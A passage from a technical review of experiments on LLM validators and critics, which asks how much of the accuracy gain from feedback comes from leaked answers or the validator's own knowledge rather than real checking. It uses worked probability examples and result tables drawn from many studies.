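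These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Cheng and colleagues used only wrong drafts, so nothing could offset the harm. The drafts also came from some of the best open models they tested, so the errors were probably more persuasive than GPT-4o-mini's. But the results rule out a general claim that reasoning models ignore drafts. The content effect depends on the combination of validator, draft and task, so a developer has to measure it again when any of them changes.

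### Changing the validator while keeping the draft

Another experiment keeps the draft fixed and changes the model that revises it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) reports such a test on 240 cases, with drafts from four models and a choice of revisers for each draft. When the initial draft had failed, the choice of reviser changed the success rate by 45 to 77 points. The source of the draft had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, though two estimates favoured one source by 8 or 9 points. These results are consistent with the second model's ability driving the outcome, but they do not show whether the more successful revisers read drafts better or need them less. The question-only condition is still needed to distinguish these explanations.

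Having the weaker model check the stronger one can reveal a benefit that superior knowledge cannot easily explain. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weaker model criticises a stronger one, which then revises its own answer. On problems from the 2024 and 2025 rounds of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the weaker model scored 40.0% and the stronger one 71.7%, rising to 75.0% with the weaker model's criticism. The competition sets 30 problems a year, so the improvement is two problems out of 60, too few to rely on. The paper also reports gains on other reasoning and alignment tasks that persisted when the stronger model alone got more attempts, so extra sampling does not fully explain them. A comparison with an empty criticism of the same form, the equivalent of the placeholder draft, would show more clearly what the criticism itself contributed.

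## Experiments on feedback that gives the answer away

When the validator writes the final answer, an experimenter can check whether it is re-solving the questions by asking it the same ones without the draft. Re-solving is harder to detect when the validator only comments and the reasoner writes the final answer. If the comments contain the answer, or enough to determine it, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 80% comes from the validator's knowledge, even though it looks like the reasoner improving its own work in response to criticism.

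### How much a comment can disclose

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and drafts "Sydney". A validator that rejects this draft can say only "wrong", also rule out Melbourne and Perth, give the decisive fact that the capital is an inland city built as the seat of government, or name Canberra.

Even that word carries information about the answer. Take a reasoner that gets 50% of four-option questions right, and a validator that replies "wrong" to every wrong draft and never to a right one. After a rejection, the reasoner picks at random among the other three options. It hits the right one a third of the time, so accuracy rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 66.7%, although the reasoner understands the questions no better than before. Fuller comments raise the score further:

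| Comment on a wrong draft | Options left | Accuracy after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | 3 | 66.7% |
| "Wrong", with one more option ruled out | 2 | 75% |
| The answer, or a fact that settles it | 1 | 100% |

Repeated feedback gives the answer away just as detailed feedback does. If the validator also rejects wrong second guesses, accuracy reaches 83.3%, and one more round raises it to 100%.

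A real validator has to check drafts against its own answers. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and rejects any draft that differs from its own answer. If the two models' errors are independent and spread evenly over the options, one round raises the reasoner's accuracy only from 50% to 55.6%, because the validator also rejects some correct drafts. But if the rounds continue until the validator accepts a draft, and the reasoner never repeats an option, accuracy reaches the validator's 80%.

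In practice, models that comment freely tend to disclose a great deal. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had four LLMs, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, watch a small model reason through problems and interrupt it at most once with a message. The LLMs had no reference answer, so any solution they disclosed came from their own ability. On 30 brain teasers, the experimenters sorted the messages by how much they gave away and compared them with messages from people doing the same job:

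| What the message disclosed | LLM teachers | Human teachers |
|---|---|---|
| The answer itself | 19.5% | 10.8% |
| A near-complete solution | 45.1% | 29.7% |
| The key mechanism | 31.0% | 27.0% |
| Anything else | 4.5% | 32.4% |

Teo and colleagues also tested whether the small model was reasoning with the help or just copying the solution from it, by making the model answer immediately after the message. This reduced the benefit in mathematics, increased the net gain in code debugging from 17 to 24 points, and barely changed the gain on brain teasers (30 points with further reasoning, 27 without). The help did not carry over to new problems that needed the same skill. When the small model had the whole assisted episode as context, its accuracy on these problems changed by between −4 and +4 points, with no significant improvement.

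### Feedback from a model that has the answer

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, wanted to know how much of a good comment a model can use. Their solvers had up to ten attempts at each question and received feedback after every wrong one. The loop stopped at a right answer, so accuracy could only rise. They compared three kinds of feedback:

- Binary feedback told the solver only that its answer was wrong.
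- For self-generated feedback, the solver saw the true answer, plus a worked solution where the dataset had one, and wrote a comment on its own attempt.
- For strong-model feedback, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the comment from the same material.

The experimenters told both writers not to reveal the answer. A filter then searched each comment for the correct option letter, the accepted forms of a name or the final number, and replaced any match with "[masked]". The surrounding reasoning steps usually stayed visible. For five-digit multiplication, the filter also hid the partial products, because a solver that had them would only need to add them.

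With GPT-4.1 mini's comments, Llama-4-Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 and 96.5% on GPQA, 26.7 and 10.6 points more than with binary feedback. The AIME difference is eight problems out of 30. On GPQA, binary feedback alone, repeated as often as necessary, was enough for about 86%. GPQA questions have four options, so a solver that crossed off each rejected option would reach 100% by its fourth attempt. The solvers were less systematic, and on two other multiple-choice tests Jiang and colleagues saw them return to the same one or two options after repeated rejections.

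Even with the best feedback, every solver levelled off below the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues estimated it would reach by using all the feedback correctly. The best models fell short by 15–25 points on AIME and 3–8 on GPQA. On four of the tests, the model o4-mini classified the problems that Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, still had wrong at the end. It attributed 63–100% of them to the solver failing to follow clear and accurate feedback. On MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA, which rely more on factual knowledge, it attributed 25–31% to the feedback itself.

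Some of this resistance may be a side effect of hiding the answer. In one example, Llama-4-Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and chose wheat. GPT-4.1 mini replied with a long paragraph urging it to find the crop that came first, and Scout chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues count this as resistance to feedback. But on a factual question, feedback that must not name the answer can tell the model little more than that its choice was wrong, and Scout still had three options left.

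Because the feedback writers saw the true answers, the experiment tests how well a solver uses a comment, not what a validator contributes from its own knowledge. A validator without the answers would sometimes argue for a wrong one, so its gains would probably be smaller.

A model writing feedback can still rely on its own beliefs when it has the correct answer. In a question about insurance law, GPT-4.1 mini had the correct option but argued for a reading of the contract that counted against it. *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025) also reports that critics that had seen the correct answer sometimes persisted in their own mistaken view. To reduce this, the researchers made the critic restate the correct answer before explaining anything.

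Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, withheld the answers from the feedback writers in their main experiment. Thirteen open models served as both students and teachers, and a student again had up to ten attempts. As a control, some students received no feedback and only an instruction to revise. The table gives the average gain over the first attempt, in points:

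| Test | Instruction to revise | Student's own feedback | Best teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Students achieved about half of the gain they had with the best teacher when they received only an instruction to revise, without any comments. That instruction came only after a wrong answer, so it also revealed that the answer was wrong. The results in the last column are somewhat inflated because the experimenters picked each student's best teacher after seeing the results.

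When a validator has the marking criteria, its comments can come close to stating the answer. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, found that critics who could see the grading rubric usually helped models fix far more of the requirements they had missed. On 30 instruction-following tasks, the gap between the best and worst of seven models was 33.3 points when each made five independent attempts. The gap shrank to 6.7 points when the models received the grader's output after each failure. On a programming test, HumanEval Pro, details of failed tests instead widened the gap from 10.8 to 51.7 points. This is probably because a model can see almost exactly what to add from a list of unmet requirements, but still has to find the fault behind a failed test.

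### Whether the critic's knowledge explains the gain

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* points out that a right answer after a critique does not prove that the critique was responsible. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tested more directly where the gain comes from. They collected small models' wrong answers to training questions and had GPT-4o-mini label the type of error in each and write a critique. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, then read five of these examples before answering a new question. The method selects examples that match the errors models of the same family tend to make.

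If the gain came simply from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge, any of its critiques should help about equally. Wu and colleagues therefore tried generic critiques, and also shuffled the error labels so that the critiques no longer matched the likely errors. The average covers four mathematics tests, of which MATH, with 5,000 questions, is the largest:

| Examples shown to the larger model | MATH | Average of four tests |
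|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worked examples | 80.5% | 56.8% |
| Small models' wrong answers, no critique | 81.0% | 57.3% |
| Generic critiques | 81.4% | 57.7% |
| Critiques with shuffled labels | 81.6% | 57.8% |
| Matched critiques | 84.0% | 59.9% |

Generic and shuffled critiques produced about a third of the average gain over ordinary examples. The rest depended on matching each critique to its wrong answer, so general exposure to GPT-4o-mini's knowledge does not explain it. But wrong answers without critiques helped little, so the critic's text was also necessary. Matched critiques may work by conveying the most useful part of what the critic knows. Ruling that out would require matched critiques written by a less capable model.

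The MATH results deserve the most weight. AIME 2025, another of the four tests, has 30 problems, and the model gave one deterministic answer to each, so scores on it should be multiples of 3.3 points, but the published 24.6% is not one.

CritICL also differs from answer-checking because its critiques concern other questions, so they cannot give away the answer to the one being tested, and because they go to a larger model than the ones that made the mistakes. The controls can still easily be applied to a validator that comments on drafts, by giving the reasoner a generic comment or one written for a different draft and measuring how much of the gain remains. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes similar controls for training a model on feedback: the critique without the answer, the answer without the critique, and a stock instruction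 to check the reasoning and redo it.

Cupiał and colleagues provide further evidence that a teacher's results depend on more than its knowledge. In roughly 30–40% of comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the teacher that solved fewer problems alone produced the better results.

### Where a reasoning trace gives up the answer

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, located the point where a stronger model's text first states the answer and measured a weaker model's accuracy before and after it. The text was a reasoning trace, which a model writes while solving a problem, rather than comments on a draft. Three stronger models each wrote a full trace for every problem. The researchers cut each trace into ten pieces and gave four weaker models the first piece, then the first two, and so on. In one version the weaker model had to answer immediately, and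 in the other it could continue the reasoning.

On AIME problems, the weaker models scored 16–46% alone, against 70–84% for the stronger models. Giving the weaker models the complete traces reduced the average gap to 0.2 points.

When the weaker models had to answer immediately, their accuracy on AIME stayed low until the answer appeared in the trace, and then rose. Among the problems that both models eventually got right, 94.5% of the weaker models' first correct answers came at or after that point. Although their own abilities differed widely, all four models improved almost in step because they were mostly copying the answer.

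When the weaker models could continue reasoning, 88% of their first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer. That figure probably overstates how much the trace helped, since it may include problems the weaker models could solve unaided, and each longer excerpt gave them another chance to succeed. But the experimenters found 494 cases in which a weaker model failed without the trace and succeeded with an excerpt that didn't yet state the answer. In about half of these, the excerpt had mainly supplied an approach, such as a useful way to set up the equations. In nearly all the others, it had supplied intermediate results. Both kinds of help come from the stronger model's ability, even though neither contains the answer.

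The pattern varied with the task. On MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, models that had to answer immediately still gave 64% of their first correct answers before the trace stated the answer, because they already knew some of the material. ZebraLogic puzzles require a whole grid of facts, such as who lives in which house. Models that had to answer immediately first solved these puzzles after seeing an average of 83% of the correct entries, compared with 38% for models that could continue reasoning.

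In *KnowRL*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model increasingly long hints for mathematics problems. Accuracy jumped once the hints included one key segment and improved little after that. The length of a comment is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals.

### What masking and leak detection miss

The simplest leak detector searches a comment for the correct answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports that such a search found the answer in at most about 8% of hints from a smaller tutor model and 2% from a larger one. Some of those matches were false alarms, because a number can appear in a hint for another reason. A more serious problem is that the search misses hints that give the answer away without stating it. A filter for "Canberra" would pass the hint about an inland city built as the seat of government. In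 the brain-teaser experiment, a perfect filter for stated answers would have caught about a fifth of the LLMs' messages and passed the 76% that disclosed a near-complete solution or the key mechanism.

In one example from Cupiał and colleagues, a student had to work out how a grid puzzle arranges four copies of a shape, and got the rotations wrong. The teacher replied with the whole rule: the original on the left, a quarter turn clockwise at the top, a half turn on the right and three quarters at the bottom. This reply determined every cell of the answer, although it didn't contain the grid itself. On its next attempt, the student produced the correct 17-by-17 grid.

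Masking can itself point to the answer. If a comment on a four-option question explains why A, C and D fail and then recommends "[masked]", the solver can tell that the answer is B. Jiang and colleagues checked that their solvers did not try to guess the masked text, but a solver can use such a clue without mentioning it. They also hid partial products in multiplication but not intermediate steps in the other mathematics tests, so some of the 26.7-point advantage on AIME may come from comments that left only the last step to do.

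Using a model as the detector helps only if it is told to count hints. For the tests where a text search would not work, Cheng, Chen and colleagues told their detector to ignore hints and partial narrowing. That was right for finding the first explicit statement of an answer, but the same instructions would miss most of what a validator's comments give away. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) defines leakage more broadly, also counting comments that reveal the decisive calculation or narrow the search so far that the learner no longer works out the key step.

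A low leak rate per comment can also be misleading when there are many rounds. Cupiał and colleagues used a model to look for leaks that made the problem trivial, and it flagged at most 5% of teachers' comments. If leaks were independent, a 5% rate would still produce at least one leak on 37% of the problems where a student received nine comments. In a separate comparison, giving teachers the correct answers raised accuracy on the language puzzles after ten attempts from 19.5% to 46.3%. That increase could come from better diagnosis or from hints that settle the answer without stating it, and counting explicit leaks cannot distinguish the two.

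Leaks can change a study's conclusions as well as its scores. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) compared several styles of feedback with and without the comments that revealed the answer. The ordinary style led to the most accurate revisions in both analyses, but two of its five significant advantages over other styles were no longer significant without those comments. The smaller sample may account for part of that change.

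## Comparisons across many pairs of reasoner and validator

The largest studies of validators that only accept or reject drafts test many pairs of models to find which raise accuracy most. Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. Each validator reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. It received no passage or reference answer, so it had to rely on the draft and its own abilities.

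Letting every reasoner try again until every validator is satisfied would be expensive, so Lu and colleagues designed verifier gain to need only one round of verdicts. It is the validator's precision, meaning the share of accepted drafts that are right, minus the reasoner's accuracy. If *a* is the accuracy of the drafts, *t* the share of right drafts that the validator accepts, and *f* the share of wrong drafts that it accepts, then

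verifier gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*

They reason that if the reasoner keeps producing drafts until the validator accepts one, the accuracy of the accepted drafts approaches the precision. To test this, they ran the full loop on all 144 pairings of twelve smaller models, with a limit of ten attempts. The correlation between verifier gain and the actual gain grew considerably between three attempts and ten. A strong correlation means that verifier gain ranks the pairings well, but the size of the predicted gain may still be wrong.

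### A validator that only compares answers

Suppose a validator never reads the reasoning in a draft. It recalls its own answer to the question and accepts the draft only if the two match. Half of the drafts are right, the validator's memory is right on 80% of questions, and the two are independent. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions with one draft each:

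| | Validator's memory is right | Validator's memory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft is right** | 400 accepted | 100 rejected |
| **Draft is wrong** | 400 rejected | 10 accepted, 90 rejected |

The validator accepts 410 drafts and 400 of them are right, so its precision is 0.40/0.41, or 97.6%. The verifier gain is 47.6 points.

If the reasoner retries each question until the validator accepts, the final answer will be the one in the validator's memory, because the validator accepts no other. That answer is right on 800 questions and wrong on the other 200, so accuracy tends to 80% and the gain to 30 points.

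The two figures differ because they weight the questions differently. The validator accepts 50% of drafts on questions whose answers it remembers correctly and only 5% on the others. Precision pools all the accepted drafts, and the first group supplies 40 of these for every one from the second. Repeated attempts produce one final answer per question, so the ratio is only 4 to 1. Precision would be the correct forecast if the system moved on to a new question after each rejection, or if the validator were equally reliable on every question. A validator that relies on memory is not equally reliable, because it makes the same mistake each time it sees the same question.

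Lu and colleagues allow up to ten attempts and keep the last draft if the validator accepts none. In the example, this happens on about 60% of the questions that the validator remembers wrongly, and just over half of those last drafts are right. Final accuracy is therefore about 86%. Accuracy peaks near 87% with a limit of seven attempts and falls towards 80% as the limit rises, because each extra attempt gives the validator another chance to accept a draft that shares its mistake.

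The validator reaches both 97.6% and 80% without examining any reasoning steps, so high precision is not evidence that a validator checks anything.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the error from pooling by drawing 64 drafts for each problem, calculating the share of accepted drafts that are right, and only then averaging across problems. In the example, this would give about 80%. The error from pooling is also large in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that a forecast based on pooled judge accuracy overstated a gain on GPQA about twofold, because the judges' accuracy depended on how hard each question was. On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, modelling the validator's error rates separately for each issue cut the average forecast error from 5.35 points to 2.74.

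### Why gains are larger across model families

Lu and colleagues sorted their pairings into three groups: models checking their own answers, models checking others in the same family (such as a large Llama 3 checking a small one), and models checking other families. In all three groups, models that solved more problems also gave more accurate verdicts. But better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than worse solvers did. Gains were smallest when models checked themselves, slightly larger within families, and largest across families.

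Validators that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards solutions that resemble the validator's own. As evidence, they measured how similar the text of two models' solutions was. When models from different families wrote more similar solutions, the validator accepted more wrong answers and the gains were smaller. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear trend.

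A validator that only compared the reasoner's answer with one it remembered would produce the same ordering without any such bias. If the reasoner and validator are each right half the time, independently, and two wrong answers still have a 10% chance of matching, the validator's precision is 0.25/0.275, or 91%, and the verifier gain is 41 points. If the validator instead always had the same answer in mind as the reasoner, as a model checking itself often does, it would accept everything and gain nothing. The 41-point gain would also disappear if the reasoner kept trying until the validator accepted an answer, because accuracy would tend to the validator's own 50%.

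Differences in ability also affect the comparison. A model has no knowledge advantage over itself, whereas a strong model checking other families checks many weaker models. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen3 models before and after the training that teaches them to reason, which raised their solving accuracy by 35.4 points on average. Training also made them much better at checking other families, while their gains from checking themselves fell. This pattern would be expected if the gains across families came from the validator being better than the reasoner, but it is equally compatible with a bias towards familiar solutions. Lu and colleagues measured gains against the reasoner's accuracy, not the validator's own solving accuracy, so their comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

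Gains also depended on the type of task. They were larger on mathematics (GSM8K and AIME), Sudoku and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. They were smaller on commonsense questions, GPQA and two parts of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check, but Lu and colleagues point out that checking the answer to a factual question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it.

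A validator without evidence can therefore do the least checking on factual questions. It can detect contradictions within a draft, but otherwise it can only compare the draft with its own knowledge, so most of any gain is likely to be leakage. A gain in mathematics could come from real checking, though memory can also contribute. The AIME set covers competitions from 1983 to 2025, and Lu and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on similar problems.

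### When the validator cannot solve the problem

Zhou and colleagues used 15 models as both reasoners and validators on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. They measured each problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it. Overall, better solvers were better validators, but the relationship depended on difficulty. It was close to a straight line for problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, validation accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard knowledge questions it barely rose with ability at all. (These figures average the accuracy on right and wrong drafts, so guessing scores 50%.)

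On the hardest reasoning questions, validators scored below 50%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a strategy they call "solve-and-match", in which the validator works out its own answer and compares it with the draft. If a question has three options and the validator has settled on a wrong one, it rejects every right draft and accepts the half of the wrong drafts that share its mistake. Its average accuracy across right and wrong drafts is then 25%. A validator that couldn't judge the drafts at all would score about 50%, so a score well below that suggests the validator is judging drafts against its own wrong answers.

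Two of their examples show this. In one, a small model correctly found a probability of 1/3. GPT-4o agreed that two of the six possible outcomes were favourable, but then said the answer should be 1/5 and rejected the draft. In the other, Qwen2.5-72B described a draft's reasoning as mostly correct but rejected its conclusion, "Uncertain", because its own answer was "No".

A third example suggests the opposite. Two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. Llama-3.1-8B gave a draft that contradicted itself, and Qwen2.5-72B spotted the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o gave a tidy solution that overlooked the case where both people pick 2. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama's draft.

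This was part of a general pattern. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If a validator always compared drafts with its own independent answer, it would do worse against Qwen3-32B only to the extent that the two models made the same mistakes or Qwen3-32B's mistakes fell on problems the validator couldn't solve. The prime-number example suggests that validators also accept well-written errors on problems they can solve.

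Weak reasoners therefore have the most to gain. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and by 2.5 points afterwards. Leakage would produce this convergence, since a validator that only matches answers pulls every reasoner towards its own accuracy. But real checking would also narrow the gap if the weaker model's errors are easier to spot, so the convergence doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

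### Whether checking is easier than answering

If models could judge answers they could not produce, that would be good evidence for checking. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, tested for this ability on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, after removing the multiple-choice ones. OpenAI's o3 answered about 20% correctly but judged other models' answers correctly about 65% of the time. As models improved, their accuracy as validators rose faster than their accuracy in answering.

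The two percentages are on different scales, however. An answer to an open question is almost never right by luck, while a yes-or-no verdict often is. The more detailed results imply that only 65 of the 500 answers judged there were right, which makes it possible to compare the validators with one that rejects everything:

| Validator | Answers accepted | Accuracy of verdicts | Precision | Verifier gain |
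|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 445 | 21.6% | 13.3% | 0.3 |
| o3, simple prompt | about 246 | 58.1% | 20.7% | 7.7 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, several stages of checks | 40 | 85.4% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 87.0% | none | none |

Rejecting every answer would give more accurate verdicts than any validator that Nie and colleagues report, but it would be useless because no correct answer would pass. Verdict accuracy on hard questions mostly reflects how often a validator rejects answers. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is more informative, and by that measure the elaborate checks helped. Of the 40 answers that passed, 16 were right, about three times the rate among all the answers.

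Claude's result also shows that validators do not always compare drafts with their own answers. Claude could answer few of these questions, and two wrong answers to an open question are seldom the same. If it had compared each draft with its own answer, it would have rejected most of them. It accepted 89%, so it accepted most drafts without making this comparison.

Nie and colleagues found that the better answerer was not always the better validator. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3, but o3's verdicts were more accurate. This is only weak evidence against the view that validation is just re-solving the question, because the comparison again uses verdict accuracy, and o3 may just have been stricter.

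*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* (2026), an ICLR workshop paper, reports that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct solutions more reliably than they rejected wrong ones, and they missed small errors in otherwise correct solutions. Explicit marking criteria improved their judgments.

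This finding is hard to reconcile with pure matching. A matching validator's verdict is right whenever its own answer is right, and also in some cases where its answer is wrong, because it rejects wrong drafts that differ from its own answer. In the earlier example, its own answers are right 80% of the time and its verdicts 89%. A model whose verdicts are less accurate than its own answers must be losing accuracy by reading the draft, most likely by giving up right answers, as Zhang and Shrestha's validators did.

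### Three explanations for the same correlation

Strong solvers tend to be strong validators, for at least three possible reasons. They may know more facts and so recognise a wrong answer on sight. They may reason better and so find the faulty step in a draft. Or they may make different errors from the reasoner, which would help even if they were no more capable. All three would raise verdict accuracy, but only the second requires the validator to examine the draft's reasoning. Averages over many pairings can't separate these explanations, because models that know more usually reason better as well.

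Some studies do suggest that it helps when models make different errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) chooses among a model's candidate answers by looking for agreement across several models. With DeepSeek-V3.2 writing the answers and models from other families on the panel, the method beat a single-model validator on all seven tests. The paper attributes the improvement to less correlated errors. But each panel member also has its own knowledge, so the comparison doesn't rule out that some of them simply knew the answers.

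*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) analyses systems that run several checks in a row. If the checks come from one validator, or from models with the same blind spots, adding more can raise reliability only up to a limit. The matching validator is an extreme case, since asking it again only draws on the same memory. The paper recommends measuring the overlap by giving the validator each of the reasoner's errors at least twice. If the verdicts on each error are strongly correlated, a developer should stop adding checks of the same type and change the model family, use tools or find another source of evidence.

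Models from different families may still make similar errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* estimates correlations of 0.67 to 0.96 between pairs of models in which mathematics and programming problems they tend to fail. The correlation was 0.83 for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, which come from different companies. Mixing their answers added 1.6 points, compared with the 5 expected if their failures had been independent.

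### Holding knowledge equal

Using the same model as reasoner and validator, as in self-correction, removes the validator's advantage in knowledge. *VeriHarness* applies this control to long office tasks, such as writing a report or completing a spreadsheet from a folder of source files. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each checked their own work on five sets of tasks, without seeing reference answers or marking criteria.

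The model attempts each task ten times. One copy of it then looks for claims on which the attempts disagree and checks them against the source files. Another copy looks for mistakes in the claims that all ten share. A third reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it. For example, if two attempts take a revenue figure from a draft report and another takes a different figure from the final one, the version history can show which is right. The average scores were:

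| Procedure | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 47.2 | 49.6 |
| Majority vote over ten attempts | 47.5 | 50.4 |
| Read ten attempts and pick the best | 47.3 | 50.6 |
| Also inspect the files, then pick and revise | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Full procedure without written guides | 51.3 | 53.8 |
| Full procedure | 53.4 | 56.1 |

Voting and reading added at most a point. Inspecting the files and revising the work added about 3.5 points over a single attempt. The model had the same files and tools on its first attempt, so inspection gave it no access to new evidence. The improvement probably came from looking at the files again with specific claims to test.

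About two points, or a third of the total gain, depended on a library of 18 human-written guides. The guides describe common faults in each type of document and how to find them, such as by checking that a growth rate covers the years in its label. They contain no answers to the tasks, but they do contain knowledge that the reasoner lacked. Using the same model as reasoner and validator therefore removes the advantage of a stronger validator, but not every outside source of knowledge.

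The gain depended on disagreement among the attempts. On one set of tasks, choosing among Claude's attempts scored 6.1 points above their average when the attempts disagreed, and 0.6 points above when they agreed. Even when all ten attempts gave the same value, it was wrong 34% of the time. A model that checks its own work tends to miss the errors it missed before. In about 70% of the cases where the model upheld a shared error, it had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step.

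With Xiang and colleagues' programming results, one can subtract the gain from using the same model as validator from the gain with a stronger validator. The difference is the part of the gain that depends on using a different model. It may overstate the effect of greater knowledge, because a different model can also reason better or have different blind spots.

### Changing the validator's family

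Researchers sometimes replace a validator with one from another model family to show that their gains are genuine. In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a system that repeatedly edits an AI agent's prompt. After each edit, a validator compares the agent's outputs under the old and new prompts and decides whether to keep the change. In the main experiments, the agent's own model was also the validator, so it might have been favouring its own style. To test this, they kept Qwen3-8B as the agent and used Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemma-4 as the validator.

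The table gives the agent's accuracy with the best variant of the method under each validator. The baseline uses scores based on known answers instead of a validator.

| Task | Baseline | Qwen3-8B validates | Claude Haiku 4.5 validates | Gemma-4 validates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-hop questions) | 77.0 | 78.5 | 80.5 | 78.2 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 78.3 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
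| HoVer (fact-checking) | 50.0 | 60.0 | 57.1 | 60.0 |
| PUPA (protecting private data) | 62.1 | 63.6 | 69.1 | 60.1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the new validators' results that the gains do not depend on a model judging itself. This is reasonable, since the gains persisted in seven of the eight comparisons. But replacing the validator cannot exclude leakage and may introduce it. There is no reason to expect a validator from another family to favour Qwen's style, but its knowledge may include the answers to HotpotQA questions, which would lead it to keep whichever prompt produces them.

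The column in which Qwen3-8B validates itself is more useful for detecting leakage, because the validator there knows no more than the agent. As validators, Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than Qwen3-8B on two tasks and worse on two, and Gemma-4 did not beat Qwen3-8B on any. Any extra knowledge in these two models made no consistent difference, but each figure is the best of six variants, chosen by test score, so small differences mean little. The validator in this system also only chooses between prompts. When a validator chooses between answers to the question being scored, its knowledge can affect the result much more directly. A study that switched to a validator from another model family would then need to check that the new validator, working alone, answers those questions no better than the reasoner.

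## Experiments that take the evidence away

Most of the validators in those pairings had no evidence to check against. To find out whether a validator uses evidence, an experimenter can remove it and see which verdicts change. Most such experiments come from automated fact-checking, in which a model receives a claim and some text and decides whether the text supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. The claims usually come from people or sentence templates instead of a reasoner, so the experiments test how a validator uses evidence, and only indirectly how well a complete answer-checking system works.

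### Judging claims without evidence

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, measured the closed-book baseline of five open models by showing them only the claim. They then added the gold evidence, meaning the sentences that the dataset lists as settling the claim. The models had to answer "supports" or "refutes" and could not abstain. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with the evidence:

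| Model | HOVER (multi-hop claims) | FEVEROUS (Wikipedia claims) | Climate-FEVER (climate claims) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55 → 61 | 62 → 76 | 72 → 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53 → 63 | 62 → 82 | 75 → 79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 → 63 | 61 → 81 | 79 → 83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 → 65 | 64 → 82 | 82 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58 → 63 | 62 → 82 | 83 → 84 |

The first number in each pair overstates what the models know, because guessing also earns points. The FEVEROUS sample was balanced between the two labels, so a model that knew 24% of the answers and flipped a coin for the rest would score 62%. On Climate-FEVER, the published results for each label imply that about 70% of the claims are labeled "refutes", so always giving that answer would score close to the lowest closed-book result. The models were not simply answering "refutes" every time, since they used both labels with some success.

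Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, tested three small models on nine sets of claims, with and without the top five snippets from a Google search. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, here multiplied by 100. Guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100. With the search results, Ministral-8B's average rose from 72.2 to 78.2, Llama-3.1-8B's from 74.7 to 77.7, and Phi-4-mini's from 69.1 to 76.5.

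The results behind these averages vary widely between datasets. Llama improved on only two of the nine, both collections of claims that human fact-checkers had examined. Its score rose from 62.9 to 74.4 on AVeriTeC and from 51.9 to 73.3 on the multilingual X-Fact. Some of the X-Fact gain may come from getting a verdict at all, since closed-book prompting led to refusals or similar responses on up to 58% of non-English inputs.

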